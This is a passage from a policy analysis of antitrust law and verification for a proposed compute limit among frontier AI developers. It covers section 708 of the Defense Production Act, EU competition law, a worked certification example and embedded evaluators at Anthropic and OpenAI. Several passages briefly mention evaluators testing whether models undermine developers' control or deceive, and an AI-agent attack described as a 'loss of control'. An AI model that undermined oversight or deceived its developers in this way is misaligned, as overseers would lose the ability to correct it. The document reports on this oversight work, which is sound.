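The case differs from a pacing agreement because the carmakers kept cleaner technology from the public for their own convenience, while developers would be holding back a technology they consider dangerous. The Commission accepted some of the carmakers' cooperation, including a common design for the AdBlue filler neck. By analogy, it might accept a shared method of counting compute more easily than a shared limit on compute.

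In 1999 the Commission exempted an agreement among washing machine manufacturers to stop making their least energy-efficient models, partly because society would benefit from lower pollution. The exemption, now in Article 101(3), requires that an agreement promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, impose only indispensable restrictions and leave substantial competition in place. Developers would have trouble meeting the first condition because they would be promising to make less progress, though they could argue that safer models are a form of progress.

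Another doctrine tolerates some restrictions that serve a legitimate public aim, but the EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that this doctrine does not cover agreements whose object is to restrict competition. The Commission placed the carmakers' agreement in that class. In the EU, the developers would also find it harder to deny that they had agreed than in the United States. Mayer Brown notes that EU enforcers can pursue algorithmic collusion without proving a formal agreement, because a concerted practice or an exchange of information is enough.

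The Commission would face a conflict if it used AI Act notices to certify a private limit, because it also enforces Article 101. Companies can ask it for informal guidance on new legal questions, and developers would be wise to do so before asking its AI Office for a certificate.

### What relief exists now

Neither the FTC nor the Justice Department has a general power to suspend the Sherman Act. Each can promise not to sue, but a private plaintiff or a state attorney general can sue anyway. Any waiver Amodei could obtain from the agencies alone would therefore have left the *Buist* lawsuit in place.

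A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter stating whether the department intends to challenge it. The letter gives only the department's intention on that date and covers only the companies that joined the request. A favourable letter would make criminal charges very unlikely, since the department says it has never brought them against a company that had fully disclosed its plans. The procedure covers proposed conduct, so developers would have to ask before limiting anything. Woodward's offer of a meeting makes this the step developers could take soonest, and most of the Chamber's panel favoured guidance of some kind. One member wanted "prompt (!) responses", which suggests that such letters can take a long time.

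**The 2014 cybersecurity statement.** The two agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Woodward alluded to this statement in September. It could cover a warning that an AI agent was attacking a particular system, including how to recognise the attack. As Mondaq notes, it does not necessarily settle questions about the pace of development, output, capabilities or release dates. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and exempts such sharing from the antitrust laws, but the exemption would not cover a company's compute total, which is neither a threat indicator nor a defensive measure.

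The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the agencies of their venture pay only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit, which would reduce the $360 million award in the earlier example to $120 million. Developers could use the Act to build and test verification tools together. However, it does not cover agreements that restrict output (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*), and it generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research.

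In that article, published in March, he proposes that Congress amend the Act to permit output restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk. Specific safety triggers would start the process, which would be transparent, time-limited and open to review. A six-month compute limit that began when a model showed a defined dangerous capability might fit this proposal, but a permanent limit would not.

The agencies published guidelines on collaboration among competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented from the withdrawal. The agencies were working on a replacement by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and several submitters asked them to protect safety work among AI laboratories. They do not appear to have published a draft by early December.

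New guidelines could say when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason. Courts would not have to follow them, but judges often find such guidelines persuasive. The old guidelines show how hard it would be to accommodate a pacing agreement. They offered a safe zone to research collaborations if at least three comparable efforts remained outside, and none to agreements that were per se illegal. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google joined a pacing agreement, the safe zone would have required at least three similar competitors to stay out of it. The members would be reluctant to keep their promises while those competitors remained outside.

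OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the body is modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA works under a federal statute, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises its rules. In 1963 the Supreme Court let an antitrust suit proceed against the New York Stock Exchange over a decision that the Commission had no power to review. An AI body without a similar statute and supervisor would not be immune from antitrust suits over a limit on training.

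If a statute required developers to stop at a defined point, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. A state could also impose a limit, since the Sherman Act does not apply to a state's own legislation. When a state lets private companies set the rule, they are protected only if the state clearly adopts that policy and actively supervises the result. The five state legislators who called in September for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" could offer neither protection, because their statement was not a law.

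Congress could also authorise the companies to agree on the limit themselves. It has already done something similar for national defence in section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they cooperate under a government-approved agreement.

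## The 2020 medical-supplies agreement

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the American government invite competitors to coordinate, and gives those that do a defence against antitrust suits and prosecutions. In August 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used it to let companies that made and distributed medical supplies coordinate during the Covid-19 pandemic. The companies gave FEMA information that competitors normally hide from one another, and FEMA set rules on what it would pass on. A compute agreement would also need an authority to collect confidential information and control what it shared. But its members would promise to limit their training compute, whereas the medical suppliers were trying to get more equipment to hospitals.

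### How an agreement comes into force

The original section 708 of the Defense Production Act, from 1950, gave companies immunity for anything they did at the President's request under a voluntary agreement, according to the law firm White & Case (2020). In 1975 Congress replaced this with a defence that depends on a public procedure, set out in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. The table compares the main steps of that procedure with the events of 2020, as described in FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) and the agency's later notices.

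| Step in section 708 | What happened in 2020 |
|---|---|
| The President finds conditions that may pose a direct threat to the national defence, and may delegate the work to a Senate-confirmed official, the sponsor | Trump delegated the power for the pandemic in March, and FEMA's administrator became the sponsor |
| The sponsor consults the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before approaching companies, and obtains the Attorney General's approval | FEMA obtained the approval and announced a meeting on 12 May |
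| The sponsor announces each drafting meeting at least seven days ahead, and the public may attend unless the subject is secret | FEMA held a public meeting on 21 May and received 34 comments |
| The sponsor certifies that the agreement is necessary, and the Attorney General finds that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve its purpose | The government published the agreement and the finding on 17 August |
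| A federal employee attends every meeting held to carry out the agreement | The first meeting took place on 13 October, partly in public |

The Attorney General must consult the FTC's chair before making the finding but does not need the chair's consent. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* found no reports of an Attorney General rejecting a proposed agreement. It suggests that sponsors and antitrust officials settle the terms together before the formal decision.

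After the agreement takes effect, the Attorney General and the FTC's chair must monitor whether participants follow its terms and whether it harms competition more than it should. Participants must keep records of what they do under the agreement and open them to inspection. The sponsor or the Attorney General can change or end the agreement in writing at any time after consulting the other. The agreement expires after five years unless both renew it.

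Section 708 requires officials to check whether competitors are keeping their agreement, which matters for mutual assurance. Section 705 of the same Act and the EU's AI Act both let officials collect compute data but give them no reason to check a promise between companies. Section 708 does not, however, require officials to tell the other participants what they find.

### What the defence covers

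To use the defence, a company that is sued or prosecuted must prove that it acted within an approved agreement and followed the rules. It must also show that the President initiated the agreement and that the government actively supervised it. The company loses the defence if the other side proves that it acted in order to violate antitrust law.

The defence applies to federal antitrust law and to similar state laws. It would therefore help against lawsuits by consumers and state attorneys general, who could still sue if federal agencies promised not to. It also covers talks held to develop an agreement that the President has initiated, even before the Attorney General approves any text. In September, Amodei sought a narrow waiver for similar talks. But the defence would not apply retroactively to talks that began without the President, so it would probably not protect the companies in the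 *Buist* lawsuit for anything they said that month.

Mondaq reports that no court has published a decision on how far the protection extends. Developers would be among the first to test it and would bear the burden of proof.

Supervising a compute limit and verifying compliance with it would require much of the same work. FEMA kept the final say over what the medical suppliers did under the agreement. To supervise a compute limit properly, its sponsor would have to examine training records, which it would also need to issue a reliable compliance certificate. If the sponsor only filed the companies' own statements, both the certificate and the legal defence would be weaker.

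### Who joined, and what they told FEMA

Companies could join only if FEMA invited them. AdvaMed, a trade association for medical device makers, asked for a place at the May meeting, and FEMA replied that it would invite relevant organisations, according to MedTech Dive. In January 2021 FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement With Private Industry To Respond To Pandemics* (2021) described the members as distributors, manufacturers, industry associations and others with relevant expertise, without naming any. FEMA had promised to announce when members joined or left and to publish a list of participants every year. An authority running a compute agreement would have to do the same, because developers need to know which rivals have made the promise.

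Each member joined along with every affiliate of which it controlled at least half. Under a similar rule, a developer could not move a forbidden training run to a subsidiary, but it might still use a company in which it held a 40% stake.

The agreement let companies share information on their supply chains, manufacturing capacity and pricing considerations. This is the kind of information that antitrust lawyers usually tell competitors never to exchange, and FEMA's terms limited how it could spread:

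- FEMA would request only the data it needed for a specific plan.
- Companies would generally give sensitive data to FEMA and not to one another. Direct sharing required a clear need and close supervision.
- FEMA would combine the data and remove names before distributing it, even to the companies working on the same plan.
- Recipients could use the data only for the plan, and FEMA would ask departing members to delete what they had received.

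FEMA promised to apply these principles "where feasible", which was a weaker commitment than a strict ban on disclosure. It also agreed to withhold trade secrets and commercial information from anyone who requested them under the Freedom of Information Act.

Combined data served FEMA's purpose well. Suppose three mask makers could produce 2, 3 and 5 million masks a week. FEMA could tell them that their combined capacity was 10 million and that hospitals needed 14 million, and each would know to expand.

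The same method would not work for a compute limit. If three developers' largest runs totalled 2.4 × 10^26 operations, each might have used 8 × 10^25, or one might have used 2 × 10^26 and the others 2 × 10^25 each. Under a limit of 10^26, all three complied in the first case, and one exceeded it in the second. Rivals need to know whether each named company complied, and FEMA's rule on removing names was meant to prevent that kind of disclosure.

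The statute allows a different rule. FEMA's agreement left the details of what members would share to separate "plans of action". A plan for a compute limit could require the sponsor to tell all participants, on the same day, whether each of the others had complied. The developers would consent to this disclosure when they signed, which would also remove most of the difficulty with federal secrecy law.

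The compute figures would be somewhat exposed to disclosure. Section 708 lets the public inspect records that participants give to officials, subject to exemptions that include confidential business information. If officials refuse a request, the requester can ask a federal court in Washington to order release, and the officials must justify the refusal. Officials should usually win because the laboratories have kept their compute totals secret, but a judge would review the figures.

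### What followed, and how it ended

FEMA implemented the agreement through the plans of action, each covering one part of the pandemic response. It announced the first, on protective equipment such as masks and gowns, in December 2020 (FEMA 2020, which also describes the October meeting). Subcommittees handled individual types of equipment. In May 2021 FEMA announced four more plans, including one for diagnostic test kits (FEMA 2021). Another plan, on transporting medical supplies by different routes, followed in February 2022.

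By then the agreement was winding down. In May 2022, FEMA's *Meetings to Implement Pandemic Response Voluntary Agreement* (2022) cancelled the remaining meetings under the transport plan because transport had improved and other efforts were addressing the same recommendations. The agreement itself was due to expire in August 2025, and it is unclear whether the government renewed it.

FEMA officials and industry representatives told Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that the agreement came too late to have a meaningful effect and duplicated other work. GAO's *Defense Production Act* notes that FEMA started preparing the agreement in April 2020 and held the first meeting to carry it out in October. Officials blamed the delay partly on the statute's waiting periods, and in November 2024 FEMA asked Congress to relax them in emergencies.

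The delay would be worse for AI. Trump's use of section 708 in June 2026 to help munitions makers work together took nine months to prepare, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. At the rate assumed earlier, a developer with 100,000 chips could complete about nine training runs of 10^26 operations in that time. The government would therefore need an agreement ready before anyone thought a limit was urgent.

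Section 708 has worked better for long-term planning. Two agreements between the Transportation Department and shipping companies, in place since the 1980s and 1990s, assure the military of cargo ships and refuelling vessels in a war. The department has renewed them every five years, and its officials told the GAO that the agreements are useful.

### From expanding supply to limiting compute

The government has not recently used section 708 for anything like a compute limit. The two agreements of Trump's second term, on munitions and nuclear fuel, both aim to increase supply. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, said the munitions agreement would help suppliers "essentially collude" while they looked for ways to raise output, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep collusion violations through Defense Production Act* (2026). The Justice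 Department described the nuclear agreements as a way to ensure that the fuel industry has enough capacity to keep American reactors running.

The law's wording is broader than this practice. Until 2009, section 708 allowed agreements to help defend the United States through preparedness programmes and "the expansion of productive capacity and supply". A promise to train smaller models would have been hard to fit under that wording. Congress then replaced these purposes with a single one, helping to provide for "the national defense", a term that now includes protecting critical infrastructure. The President could find that AI agents capable of attacking power grids or hospitals may pose a direct threat to the national defence, and that a limit on training would reduce the threat while defenders prepared.

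The 2020 agreement also weakens the objection that section 708 cannot cover restraints on trade. Among other things, it let companies allocate scarce supplies and avoid overlapping distribution. Normally, competitors that agreed on who would supply which customers could face criminal charges. So section 708 has protected the kind of conduct that antitrust law treats most severely, when the government judged that the purpose justified it.

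Opponents would still have good arguments. The section's title still refers to "expansion of production capacity and supply", and judges may consult a title when the text is unclear. FEMA's rules, reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950*, repeat the older purpose of expanding supply. An opponent could also argue that slowing American laboratories harms the national defence if Chinese laboratories continue. The President's finding would be a political answer to that argument, but a court might want clearer authority from Congress before accepting that a law for mobilising industry could be used to restrain it.

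The Attorney General would face the narrower question of whether a less anticompetitive agreement, or none, would serve the purpose. As in court, a flat limit of several years would be harder to justify than a six-month limit tied to a specific danger, because of the less restrictive alternatives. Developers would benefit from having the Attorney General weigh safety against competition before the developers acted. In an ordinary antitrust case, a judge who followed *Professional Engineers* might refuse to consider safety at all.

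### Cheating under an approved agreement

The medical suppliers had little reason to cheat, because the government wanted them to produce as many supplies as possible. But an AI developer could gain a large lead by breaking a compute limit, and section 708 has no fine for breaking an agreement's terms.

Its main sanction, loss of the antitrust defence, also works poorly against AI developers. A munitions maker that goes beyond the approved terms and fixes prices loses the defence and can be sued. But a developer that secretly trains a larger model is competing harder, which antitrust law does not punish.

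A developer that broke the limit may face an indirect penalty. The defence requires a company to have "acted in accordance with the terms" of the agreement, so a plaintiff could argue that the developer had lost its protection for the whole agreement, including its original promise to restrain itself. It might then owe customers three times the losses they suffered because the other developers held back, while those developers kept their defence. No court has ruled on that argument.

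The rules on leaving would be more useful. Members of FEMA's agreement had to give 15 days' written notice before withdrawing, and FEMA would then tell the other members the date. If a developer in a pacing agreement gave notice on 1 March under the same rule and began a 29-day run above the limit on 16 March, its rivals would have known about its departure for six weeks by the time the run ended. Under California's law, a developer could finish a similar run before it published the change to its safety framework.

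The government could also end the arrangement even if no developer cheated. If the Attorney General terminated the agreement, developers that continued to honour the limit together the next day would have no legal defence for doing so. A new administration might use this power quickly, and developers would have to plan for that when deciding how far to rely on the agreement.

### Who would have to act

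The President would have to initiate the agreement or delegate the task. Commerce would be a natural sponsor because it designed the 2024 survey on training compute and has power under section 708. Commerce would need suitable rules, since the defence covers only companies that comply with them. The Energy Department has its own rules for these agreements, according to the eCFR. Commerce could try to use FEMA's, but a careful sponsor would first remove their reference to expanding supply. The Attorney General must approve any new rule, and the sponsor must publish it at least 30 days before it takes effect.

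Officials would probably be reluctant to support an agreement under section 708. Ferguson, who expressed suspicion of the industry's request in September, could not block an agreement but would have to monitor it. The Attorney General could block one, and Koenig reported in October that the administration saw the request as an attempt by the industry to protect itself from competitors.

The statute partly addresses that criticism by requiring participants to be "reasonably representative" of their industry or a segment of it. The sponsor therefore could not simply approve a private arrangement among the three largest laboratories. Smaller developers such as Cohere could ask for a place, as AdvaMed did. A larger group would make the agreement fairer but also give each developer more rivals to worry about.

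### Foreign authorities

The defence in section 708 covers only American law, so the European Commission could still investigate the same agreement under Article 101. Developers could not claim that the American government had forced them to take part, because an agreement under section 708 is voluntary. The public notices and published text would also make the agreement easy to prove.

A separate American statute, the U.S. Code's *International voluntary agreements*, governs how oil companies may coordinate when several countries respond jointly to a supply emergency. Officials must consult the Secretary of State when they write the statute's procedures. Section 708 has no similar requirement, and there is no provision for foreign competition authorities to recognise an agreement. Even the oil statute gives immunity only from American antitrust law.

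If the developers asked the Commission for guidance while the American sponsor was still drafting the text, and the Commission objected, the companies with the most European customers would have the strongest reason to withdraw. The sponsor would then have to decide whether the remaining members had enough assurance to continue.

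## A worked example: certifying a compute limit among three developers

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, each have 100,000 chips and plan a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations for early 2027. They promise one another not to start a run above 10^26 operations between 1 January and 30 June. Each company files its compute records with a public authority every month, and each consents in writing to the authority issuing a yes-or-no compliance certificate. Assume the authority has a legal mandate to check the promise, and the agreement has antitrust protection like that offered by section 708 of the Defense Production Act. Even then, the certificates have to give A enough confidence in B and C to keep its own promise.

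### The procedure, month by month

The developers must first agree on what counts as a run and when one starts. They could adopt the European Commission's counting guidelines, add the compute of any parent model, which the guidelines leave out, and fix a numerical precision. A run planned to exceed 10^26 would start with its first training step, and a smaller run would start on the day its forecast rose above that. If the promise covered only new runs, developer A could begin its large run on 31 December and truthfully report that it had started nothing since. The developers would therefore list every run already under way and apply the limit to those as well.

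By the fifth of each month, each company would file a list of the chips it owns or rents, a forecast for its largest runs and a log of every job above 10^24 operations. A job of that size would occupy all 100,000 chips for about seven hours. Because a company could split a large run into many small jobs, the log would also show which jobs continued from a model saved by an earlier job. If the developers agreed to estimate totals to within 10%, the authority could safely pass any estimated total up to 9.1 × 10^25 operations.

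Officials would then have ten days to check the companies' logs. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips can perform about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, so a company whose log accounted for 6 × 10^25 would have to explain the rest. Officials would also examine some jobs at random and visit data centres without notice.

On the 15th, at the same hour, they would send all three companies all three results. Each result would be "kept", "not kept" or "could not determine". Nuclear inspectors also need that third option. To stop a cheat from relying on it, the developers could treat a result of "could not determine" two months in a row as a breach.

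Even a perfect check would leave a cheat with a head start. If B began its 3 × 10^26 run on 1 March, the March results would reach A and C on 15 April, by which time B would have performed about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. If A and C started their own runs that day, they would finish 45 days after B. If B began on 31 March, the gap would be only 15 days, so a cheat would prefer to start at the beginning of the month.

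**Disputes.** If officials thought B had broken the limit, they would tell B on the 12th and give it three days to point out an error. If B still objected, they would issue "not kept" on the 15th, note that B contested it, and pass the case to a panel that had taken no part in the check. The panel would have 14 days to decide, and B would suspend the disputed run while it waited. At $2 per chip-hour, the suspension would cost B at most about $67 million, and less if B used the chips to serve customers.

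The harder choice is what A and C may do during those 14 days. If they can start their own large runs at once, a single false accusation by the authority could end the agreement. If they have to wait, a cheating company that ignores the order to suspend gains another two weeks. The authority would issue 18 results over six months. If all three companies were faithful and each result had a 5% chance of being a false accusation, the chance of at least one false accusation would be 60%. At 1% per result, it would still be about 17%.

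The promise would end on 30 June, but the June results would not arrive until 15 July. If B started its large run on 1 June, it would be 30 days ahead of A, which would be free to start on 1 July anyway. A can foresee this and may decide to cheat in June as well. To reduce that temptation, each developer could deposit money with a neutral agent, who would return it only after the June result. The authority would need to keep the filings for some time after that result, because it could not correct a false certificate without them.

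### Consent, and what happens when a company withdraws it

American and European secrecy rules protect these filings largely for the benefit of the company that made them, so the company's consent is the most general way to let an official answer its rivals' questions. A developer can also give the same signed consent to the Commerce Department, the European Commission and a private auditor.

In December, before any of them knew what its own answers would be, A, B and C would each sign a consent that named the recipients, set out the three possible answers and allowed the release of any of them. The consent would cover every month and last until officials had issued the June result. A company can waive only its own protection, so if B rents servers, the cloud provider may have to sign too.

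Suppose C withdraws its consent on 10 April, five days before the March results. Officials who relied on that consent would probably have to say nothing about C's filing. But the agreement could let them announce the withdrawal, since it is not part of the filing.

How much A should infer from C's withdrawal depends on how often honest companies withdraw. Suppose A thought there was a 20% chance that C was cheating, the authority catches 90% of cheats, and every cheat it catches withdraws. If 5% of honest companies also withdraw, perhaps on their lawyers' advice, C's withdrawal raises the chance that it cheated to 82%. If 30% do, the chance rises only to 43%. The developers should therefore make honest withdrawals rare. They could require 15 days' notice, as FEMA did in its medical-supplies agreement, and provide that a withdrawal never affects a month that has already ended.

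### What a clean certificate is worth

Before it sees any certificate, A thinks there is a 20% chance that B has started a forbidden run. Assume for now that the authority never accuses a faithful company. In 1,000 such cases, B would be faithful in 800 and receive a clean certificate every time. It would cheat in the other 200, and an authority that detected 90% of cheats would miss 20 of them. Of the 820 clean certificates, 20 would be false, so a clean certificate should lower A's estimate of the chance that B cheated to about 2.4%.

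If the authority detects a share d of cheats, A's remaining doubt is 0.2(1 − d) / (1 − 0.2d). The table also shows A's doubt about B and C together, assuming A was equally suspicious of both and that they decide independently whether to cheat.

| Share of cheats detected | Chance that B cheated despite a clean certificate | Chance that at least one of B and C did |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
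| 50% | 11.1% | 21.0% |
| 10% | 18.4% | 33.4% |

Without certificates, A's doubt about B would be 20% and its doubt about the pair 36%. A clean certificate from an authority that finds one cheat in ten therefore barely reduces A's doubt.

If A would withdraw from the agreement whenever its doubt about B exceeded 10%, the authority would have to detect about 56% of cheats. Setting the formula equal to 0.1 gives 0.1 = 0.18d. If A instead applied the 10% limit to the chance that at least one of B and C was cheating, the authority would have to detect about 78%.

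A less nervous developer would need a much lower detection rate. In the game described at the start, A keeps the limit if it is more than two-thirds sure that both rivals are keeping it. Without certificates, A is 64% sure, so it cheats. If an authority that detects half of all cheats certifies both rivals, A becomes 79% sure and keeps the limit. A detection rate just above 10% would be enough.

Nobody has measured a detection rate for hidden training runs, so A would have to estimate one. Suppose it thinks that B, if it cheated, would use its own data centres 60% of the time and servers rented through another company 40% of the time. If the authority would find 95% of the hidden runs in B's own data centres and 10% of those on rented servers, it would detect 61% overall, which passes A's test. But if B knows that officials rarely look at rented servers, it will use them, and the detection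 rate will fall to 10%. A should therefore judge the authority by its lowest detection rate across the places where B could hide a run.

Repeated checks help only if later ones can catch what earlier ones missed. If the authority had an independent 50% chance of finding B's run each month, A's doubt would fall from 11.1% after one clean certificate to 5.9% after two and 3.0% after three. But if officials missed the run in March because they never inspect the company that rented B the servers, they will miss it in April and May too.

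### What rivals can work out from the answers

A learns from a clean certificate that B's largest run was under 10^26 operations. If the authority withholds the certificate, A can infer that something is wrong even without a stated reason, because A knows that companies that keep their promises normally receive one. If the authority reports "not kept", A also learns roughly when B's forbidden run began, because officials check each month, and can estimate when the resulting model will reach customers.

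Any added figure reveals more. If the authority announced that the largest runs of B and C together used 1.3 × 10^26 operations, B and C could each subtract its own figure and learn the other's. A could combine the total with the two clean certificates, which show that neither company exceeded 10^26, and infer that each company's largest run used at least 3 × 10^25. A total for all three would protect them better, but any two could share their figures and work out the third.

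Explanations can also reveal confidential information. METR had this problem with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to withhold. The compute authority could avoid much of this problem by issuing only the three agreed answers, worded the same way every month, and giving its reasons only to the company concerned and the dispute panel.

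### Mistakes, pressure and rivals abroad

A false certificate would mislead rivals and help the cheat. In the payoffs used at the start, B gets 2 from breaking the limit if A distrusts B and breaks it too, but 3 if a false certificate persuades A to hold back. A weak authority that rivals trust too much could therefore make cheating more attractive than it would be without certificates.

A might have no one to sue for its losses. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the US government over some wrongs by its employees, excludes claims of misrepresentation. The developers could instead agree that any developer that cheated would forfeit its deposit to the others. If officials discovered in May that B's March certificate was wrong, they would have to tell A and C at the same time and re-examine the other months. They might be reluctant to admit the error, so the panel that hears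 disputes should also be able to reopen past results.

Governments may press the authority in either direction. President Trump disagreed with the industry's call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express. A federal official who wanted to please him could leave the certificates unissued, or read B's ambiguous records generously so that a favoured company could carry on. California, by contrast, sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A company being sued by a state would hesitate to give compute logs to another arm of that state, and its rivals might wonder whether the lawsuit had influenced a "not kept" finding.

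Fixed issue dates and published criteria would make interference easier to notice, since everyone would see if a certificate was missing on the 15th. A rule against using the filings in other cases would make companies more willing to supply them. But no procedure would help if a government closed the office.

Suppose that D, a fourth developer, trains on its own machines in a country where the authority has no power. If A thinks there is a 20% chance that D will exceed the limit, then even with perfect certificates for B and C, A would still see a 20% chance that someone in the group will exceed it, twice what A will tolerate. D could invite a private auditor that the others trust, since an auditor working under contract needs no jurisdiction. If D refused, the other three might still accept a limit that lasts less time than their lead over D. They would tolerate a six-month limit more readily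 if they believed D was a year behind than if they believed it was three months behind. Amodei's September proposal left cooperation with governments such as China's to its last stage, which Holland & Knight describes as needing verified compliance and international inspections.

### Who could issue the certificate

Possible certifiers include a regulator, outside evaluators who work inside a company, and the auditors that six companies agreed to hire under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026.

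| | Regulator | Embedded evaluators | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The government | The developer | The developer |
| Access to compute records | Whatever the law lets officials demand | Whatever the developer grants | Not settled |
| Who receives the findings | Rivals, if the developer consents | The public, after redactions | A committee of the developer's board |
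| Cost to a developer that misleads them | Fines or prosecution | Damage to its reputation, and any contract penalty | No penalty in the accord |

A regulator can best deter false records. Evaluators and auditors can start sooner, may have more technical skill, and can work in countries where the regulator has no power, but the company they examine sets the terms of the examination.

### What Anthropic has done

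Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on 12 September in Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. On 15 October it announced that it had started giving METR access like an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Compute records are not on that list, so METR may be able to see what a certificate would require.

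Anthropic might be able to redact METR's answer before it is published. To explain why the company uses evaluators, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as an example of what it cannot share publicly because it is commercially sensitive. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Before relying on METR, A's rivals would want Anthropic to agree in writing not to redact a yes or no on the limit.

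Anthropic is creating three levels of access for evaluators. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. They would be useless as issuers because Anthropic could block a finding of "not kept". Evaluators at the two higher levels can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

A rival would also care who pays the evaluator. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models, KSL reports. By contrast, Anthropic directly pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should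 have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

METR's November report on Anthropic is the closest thing yet to a compute certificate, because it published a finding about the growth of training compute without the underlying figures. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish described this work as separate from the embedded evaluators. METR's work still shows that an outsider can see confidential compute data and publish a conclusion about it.

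Evaluators find it harder to give a yes or no answer when the promise is vague. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but called it "plausible" that the models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Even with extensive private data, the evaluators could not say for certain. A compute limit is a number, so an evaluator with complete logs should be able to give a firmer answer.

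### What OpenAI has done

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR and three AI research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. None of them was assigned to check how much compute OpenAI uses. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training.

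*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six that Apollo has inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. This resembles the rule proposed above for withdrawn consent, because the refusal becomes public even though the information does not.

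Transluce's contract with OpenAI would rule out a compute certificate, because it prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A developer that had secretly broken a limit would almost certainly keep the model in-house at first. Transluce has six weeks from early December, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access, although Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Disputes go to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. A, B and C could not rely on a dispute panel that sat inside one of the companies.

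Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of the research teams and choose which staff they meet. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the voluntary programme but concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise.

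Unequal access would undermine mutual assurance even if every evaluator were honest. Suppose the evaluators inspecting A could detect 90% of breaches and those inspecting B only 10%. If both companies received clean certificates, B would put the chance that A had cheated at 2.4%, while A would put the chance that B had cheated at 18.4%. A would withdraw, even though both companies had volunteered for inspection. The developers would need to give their evaluators the same access, ideally under one standard contract.

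Evaluators would also need more time than they have had. According to Mother Jones, the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site at OpenAI and gave much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's. An issuer examining three companies every month could not work that way.

### What the accord's signatories have done

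Trump signed the one-page accord with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promises to monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team test those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the results. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and creates no government certification process. The accord does not specify what the auditors must test.

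An auditor working under the accord would therefore ask whether a company's controls work as intended. B's controls could work as intended while B trained a model three times larger than it had promised A and C, and the auditor would have no reason to tell either of them.

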